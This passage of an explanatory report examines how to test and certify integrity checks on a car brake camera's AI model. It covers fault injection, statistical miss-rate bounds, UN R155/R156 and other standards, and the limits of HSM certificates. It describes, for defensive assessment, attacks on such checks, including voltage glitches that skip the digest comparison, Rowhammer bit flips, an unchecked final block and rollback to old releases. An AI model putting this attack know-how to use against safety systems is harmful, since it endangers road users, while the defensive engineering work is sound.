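| Inject faults during the comparison | Disturb the voltage or clock while the HSM compares a wrong digest | No valid brake message; a crash or reset is acceptable |

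The test equipment should record the messages on the link to the brake controller. The camera's own log is weaker evidence, because a faulty camera could log "model rejected" and still send detections.

A camera that never sent a valid message would pass every test in the table except the one with the expired certificate. The plan therefore also needs many runs with an unmodified, approved release, in which the camera must start normally and keep working. These runs show how often it raises false alarms.

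Timing tests should use the heaviest load the camera will face, including the message authentication codes for its brake messages. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* that encryption and authentication take up processor time and can delay urgent messages.

The tests must also include the worst case, a flip just after the check has read the block. Only 1 in 100 randomly timed flips would fall within the slowest 1% of detection times, so it is quicker to trigger the flip at that moment.

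The engineers will probably need a camera with an open debug port to change the running model. That port is closed on cameras in finished cars, so the tested device differs from the one on sale. Writing about simulation, Bloomfield and colleagues say that engineers who adapt a system to suit the test environment have to justify why the results still apply. Here the engineers could show that both versions of the camera run identical software, and repeat on a production camera the tests that don't need the port.

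### What a clean result proves

Suppose the camera misses a fraction p of all changes. The chance that it catches all of n independent changes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true miss rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Trials, all without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate |
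|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger n, the bound is about 3/n. The QCar experiment had five tampering events under each condition, so detecting all five in any one condition is compatible with missing nearly half of all changes. Combining the conditions lowers the bound, but only if the miss rate is the same at every speed and checking interval.

Whether a 1% miss rate is acceptable depends on how often changes occur. Server memory data suggested at most 39 memory faults a year in one million cars with one chip each. If the camera missed 1% of them, one fault would go undetected about every two and a half years across the fleet. For accidental faults, 299 trials may therefore be plenty, provided that the test changes resemble real faults.

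The trials also have to be independent. Flipping the same bit 299 times counts as only one trial, because the same code compares the same two digests each time. The engineers should randomly vary the bit, block, timing, temperature and load. They should also use several cameras, because 299 trials on one camera would not show whether others in the batch have badly soldered memory chips.

A digest comparison that fails even once has a cause, so if the camera misses a change, the engineers should find the cause, fix it and start counting again from zero. They should do this rather than extend the test to 473 trials in total, which would support a 1% bound if there were no further misses.

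### Why this doesn't cover an attacker

The formula assumes that changes in the field come from the same mix as changes in the test, but an attacker looks for a change that the camera misses and uses it every time.

The camera's 25 MB model has 6,103 full blocks of 4 KB and a last block of only 2,112 bytes. If the programmer mistakenly rounds the block count down, the camera never checks the last block. A random flip lands there about once in 12,000 trials, so a camera with this error has a 97.5% chance of passing 299 random trials. The statistical bound is still correct, because the true miss rate is 0.008%, far below 1%. But an attacker who has read the code can change a weight in the last block and succeed every time.

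Fault injection has the same problem. Suppose one voltage glitch in 10,000 makes the HSM skip the comparison. The camera has a 97% chance of surviving 299 glitches in the laboratory. An attacker who tries once a second will get through in under three hours on average. If the HSM compares the digests twice, at random moments, and the two glitches succeed independently, the average rises to about three years.

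Random trials therefore need support from other evidence. Tests at the boundaries, such as the first and last block, would reveal the rounding error. A mathematical proof or a careful review of the comparison code can cover every input. An independent team that knows the design can also try to break it. The report should state how long the team had and what equipment it used, because "four people failed in six weeks with €10,000 of tools" is more useful than "the camera passed penetration testing".

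This evidence also becomes outdated as attackers learn new methods. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically, and whenever a safety-related component changes or someone discovers a new vulnerability.

### An AI-specific checklist

General security rules rarely mention model weights. An exception is *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. In it, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) ask developers to document the measures, "such as signatures or checksums", that protect the integrity of the training data, the trained model and other stored data, both during training and in use. This would cover the camera's weights and settings file, and doesn't require an HSM.

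The catalogue also requires developers to set a limit on acceptable risk before they choose their measures. They estimate the damage from a loss of integrity and its probability over the system's lifetime, consider the worst case, and explain why their limit is appropriate. Further requirements cover how the system detects a loss of integrity and how it responds, such as by running a diagnostic check, shutting down or switching to a safe state.

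Poretschkin and colleagues label each requirement as a matter of documentation, testing or process. The requirement on signatures and checksums needs only documentation, which is a weakness because a supplier could satisfy it by clearly describing a check that doesn't work. Among the requirements for integrity and availability, only the one on coping with many requests has a testing label.

The catalogue's requirements for functional safety are stricter. They include a real-world test in which the installed system must detect every relevant cause of malfunction and then respond correctly. An assessor of the brake camera should apply this requirement to the integrity checks too, since a failed check can put people in danger.

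### What the UN vehicle rules require

The main cybersecurity rule for cars is UN Regulation 155 (R155). It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a page from the vehicle security company VicOne.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, and the certificate lasts at most three years. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must assess the risks exhaustively, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and do "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval. The authority or technical service then tests a vehicle itself, concentrating on the highest risks. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer's testing was inadequate, but the regulation doesn't set a required number of trials.

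R155 mentions HSMs as an example of how to protect stored keys, so a manufacturer can use another method. Cryptographic modules should follow recognised standards, and a manufacturer has to justify using one that doesn't.

An annex lists threats and matching protections. Several fit the brake camera well:

| Attack on the camera | Closest threat in R155 | Protection listed |
|---|---|---|
| Raised detection threshold | Falsified settings of key functions, such as brake data | Access control |
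| Old release | Replay attack that downgrades a controller's software | Checking that messages are authentic and intact |
| Backdoor added before signing | Software manipulated before the update process | Secure update procedures |
| Stolen signing key | Compromise of the software provider's keys | Security controls for stored keys |
| Flood of requests | Denial of service on the internal network | Measures to detect the attack and recover |

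The listed protections wouldn't be enough to support the main claim. Access control doesn't stop Rowhammer from flipping a bit of the threshold in memory. An old release is authentic and intact, so authenticity and integrity checks won't keep it out without a version counter. If a listed protection isn't sufficient, R155 requires the manufacturer to add another.

After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that its protections still work. It must also keep the approval documents available for at least ten years after production ends. If the last car with this camera leaves the factory in 2033 and stays on the road until 2048, that minimum period ends five years before the car goes out of use.

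UN Regulation 156 (R156), which covers software updates, took effect on 22 January 2021 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021). Slides from the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021) summarise its requirements for vehicles. The manufacturer has to protect the delivery of updates and ensure that they are intact and authentic. A vehicle that updates over the air should start an update only if it has enough power, and restore its functions if the update fails. Storing two complete releases in the camera would help it recover from a failed update.

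R156 also uses software identification numbers, which an inspector can read from the vehicle and which the manufacturer must protect. If someone changes a weight in the model, the camera will still report the same number, so the inspector also needs an attestation that contains the model's digest. The manufacturer can link the two by listing the number in the reference certificate.

These rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), a page from a site that tracks vehicle regulations, records that the UN's World Forum for vehicle rules has adopted a revision of R156. According to the page's summary, the original proposal updates the provisions on identification numbers. GlobalAutoRegs also describes non-mandatory draft guidance from April 2026, which suggests that manufacturers show compliance through documents, presentations and audits. A proposal from May 2026 would add provisions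 on software identification to several other regulations, including the one on automatic emergency braking. Manufacturers would have to tell the technical service which hardware and software affect performance, and this ought to include the brake camera's machine-learning model.

### Other standards and laws

Engineering standards help manufacturers meet these rules. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that R155 maps closely to ISO/SAE 21434 and that ISO 24089 is the closest standard to R156. ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how to manage cybersecurity risks from concept to decommissioning.

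ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is protection against hazards caused by malfunctions. Klüver and colleagues distinguish between random faults, such as a failed memory cell, and systematic ones, such as a design error. Cybersecurity standards such as ISO/SAE 21434 cover intentional faults. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. An engineer could use ISO/PAS 8800 to argue that the approved model is good enough, and ISO/SAE 21434 to argue that the car runs that model.

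Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist unauthorised attempts to alter their outputs or performance. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for cars to vehicle law, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the brake camera. It is more likely to apply directly to an AI-based medical device. Klüver and colleagues observed in 2024 that the European standards needed to show compliance with the Act didn't exist yet.

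The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital components, and its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. It requires products to protect data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes, which is quite close to what a model check does. It excludes cars and medical devices that already fall under their own EU rules, but it would normally cover an industrial controller sold separately.

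Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected medical devices to give reasonable assurance of the devices' cybersecurity. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that devices authenticate software and check its integrity. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that ignores it should expect questions.

| Rule or standard | What it asks for | Is an HSM required? |
|---|---|---|
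| R155 | Managed risks, tested protections | No, it is an example |
| R156 | Authentic, intact updates | No, a result |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | A process for cybersecurity risks | No |
| ISO 26262 | Control of random and systematic faults | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument for AI in vehicles | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resistance to unauthorised changes | No, a result |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Protection of data, programs and settings | No, a result |
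| FDA guidance | Authenticated software, integrity checks | No |

A manufacturer could therefore meet all of these without an HSM, but it would need another way to show that its keys and references are safe.

### What a hardware certificate covers

Each of the three common kinds of HSM certificate covers only part of the path from the signed release to the brakes, but suppliers often present one as proof that the whole system is secure.

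FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules. An accredited laboratory tests whether the module uses approved algorithms, handles keys properly and checks itself for errors. The standard has four levels, and the higher ones require more protection against physical tampering. The laboratory doesn't examine which data a customer sends to the module, so the certificate doesn't show that the design is protected against malicious software that submits the digest of a clean copy of the model.

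Common Criteria is an international scheme in which evaluators compare a product with its security target, a document that lists the threats, the protections and the assumptions. An assessor has to read the target, because the evaluation result doesn't cover attacks that the target excludes. The evaluation level mainly shows how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product. Even thorough evaluations can miss a flaw. About 80 evaluations missed a timing leak in Infineon's secure elements.

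A safety rating concerns accidental faults. ISO 26262 uses four levels, from ASIL A (the lowest) to ASIL D. *Automotive Cybersecurity Starts with Chips & IP* (Neustadter, 2021) describes a Synopsys HSM design that the company rates ASIL B for random faults and ASIL D for systematic ones. Its safety features include two processor cores that run in step, error-correcting memory and a watchdog timer. A buyer who sees only "ASIL D" could overestimate the protection against random faults, such as a failing circuit. Neustadter lists protections against attackers separately, and neither rating measures how well they work.

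| Part of the path | FIPS 140-3 for the HSM | Common Criteria for the HSM | Safety rating for the HSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and algorithms in the HSM | Yes | Yes, if in the security target | Accidental faults only |
| Code that hashes the weights in the TEE | No | No | No |
| Weights in working memory | No | No | No |
| Link between the output and the checked model | No | No | No |
| Brake controller's response | No | No | No |

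These certificates still save the manufacturer from having to test the HSM's cryptography, and one of them is an obvious way to meet R155's requirement for recognised standards. But the assessor needs separate evidence for all the other rows.

The assessor should also check that the HSM's certificate covers the version in use, because a certificate normally applies to particular hardware and firmware. An update that fixes a bug in the HSM can therefore leave the camera running uncertified firmware. Attackers may already know about the bug, so the manufacturer should usually install the fix anyway and have the new version evaluated as soon as possible.
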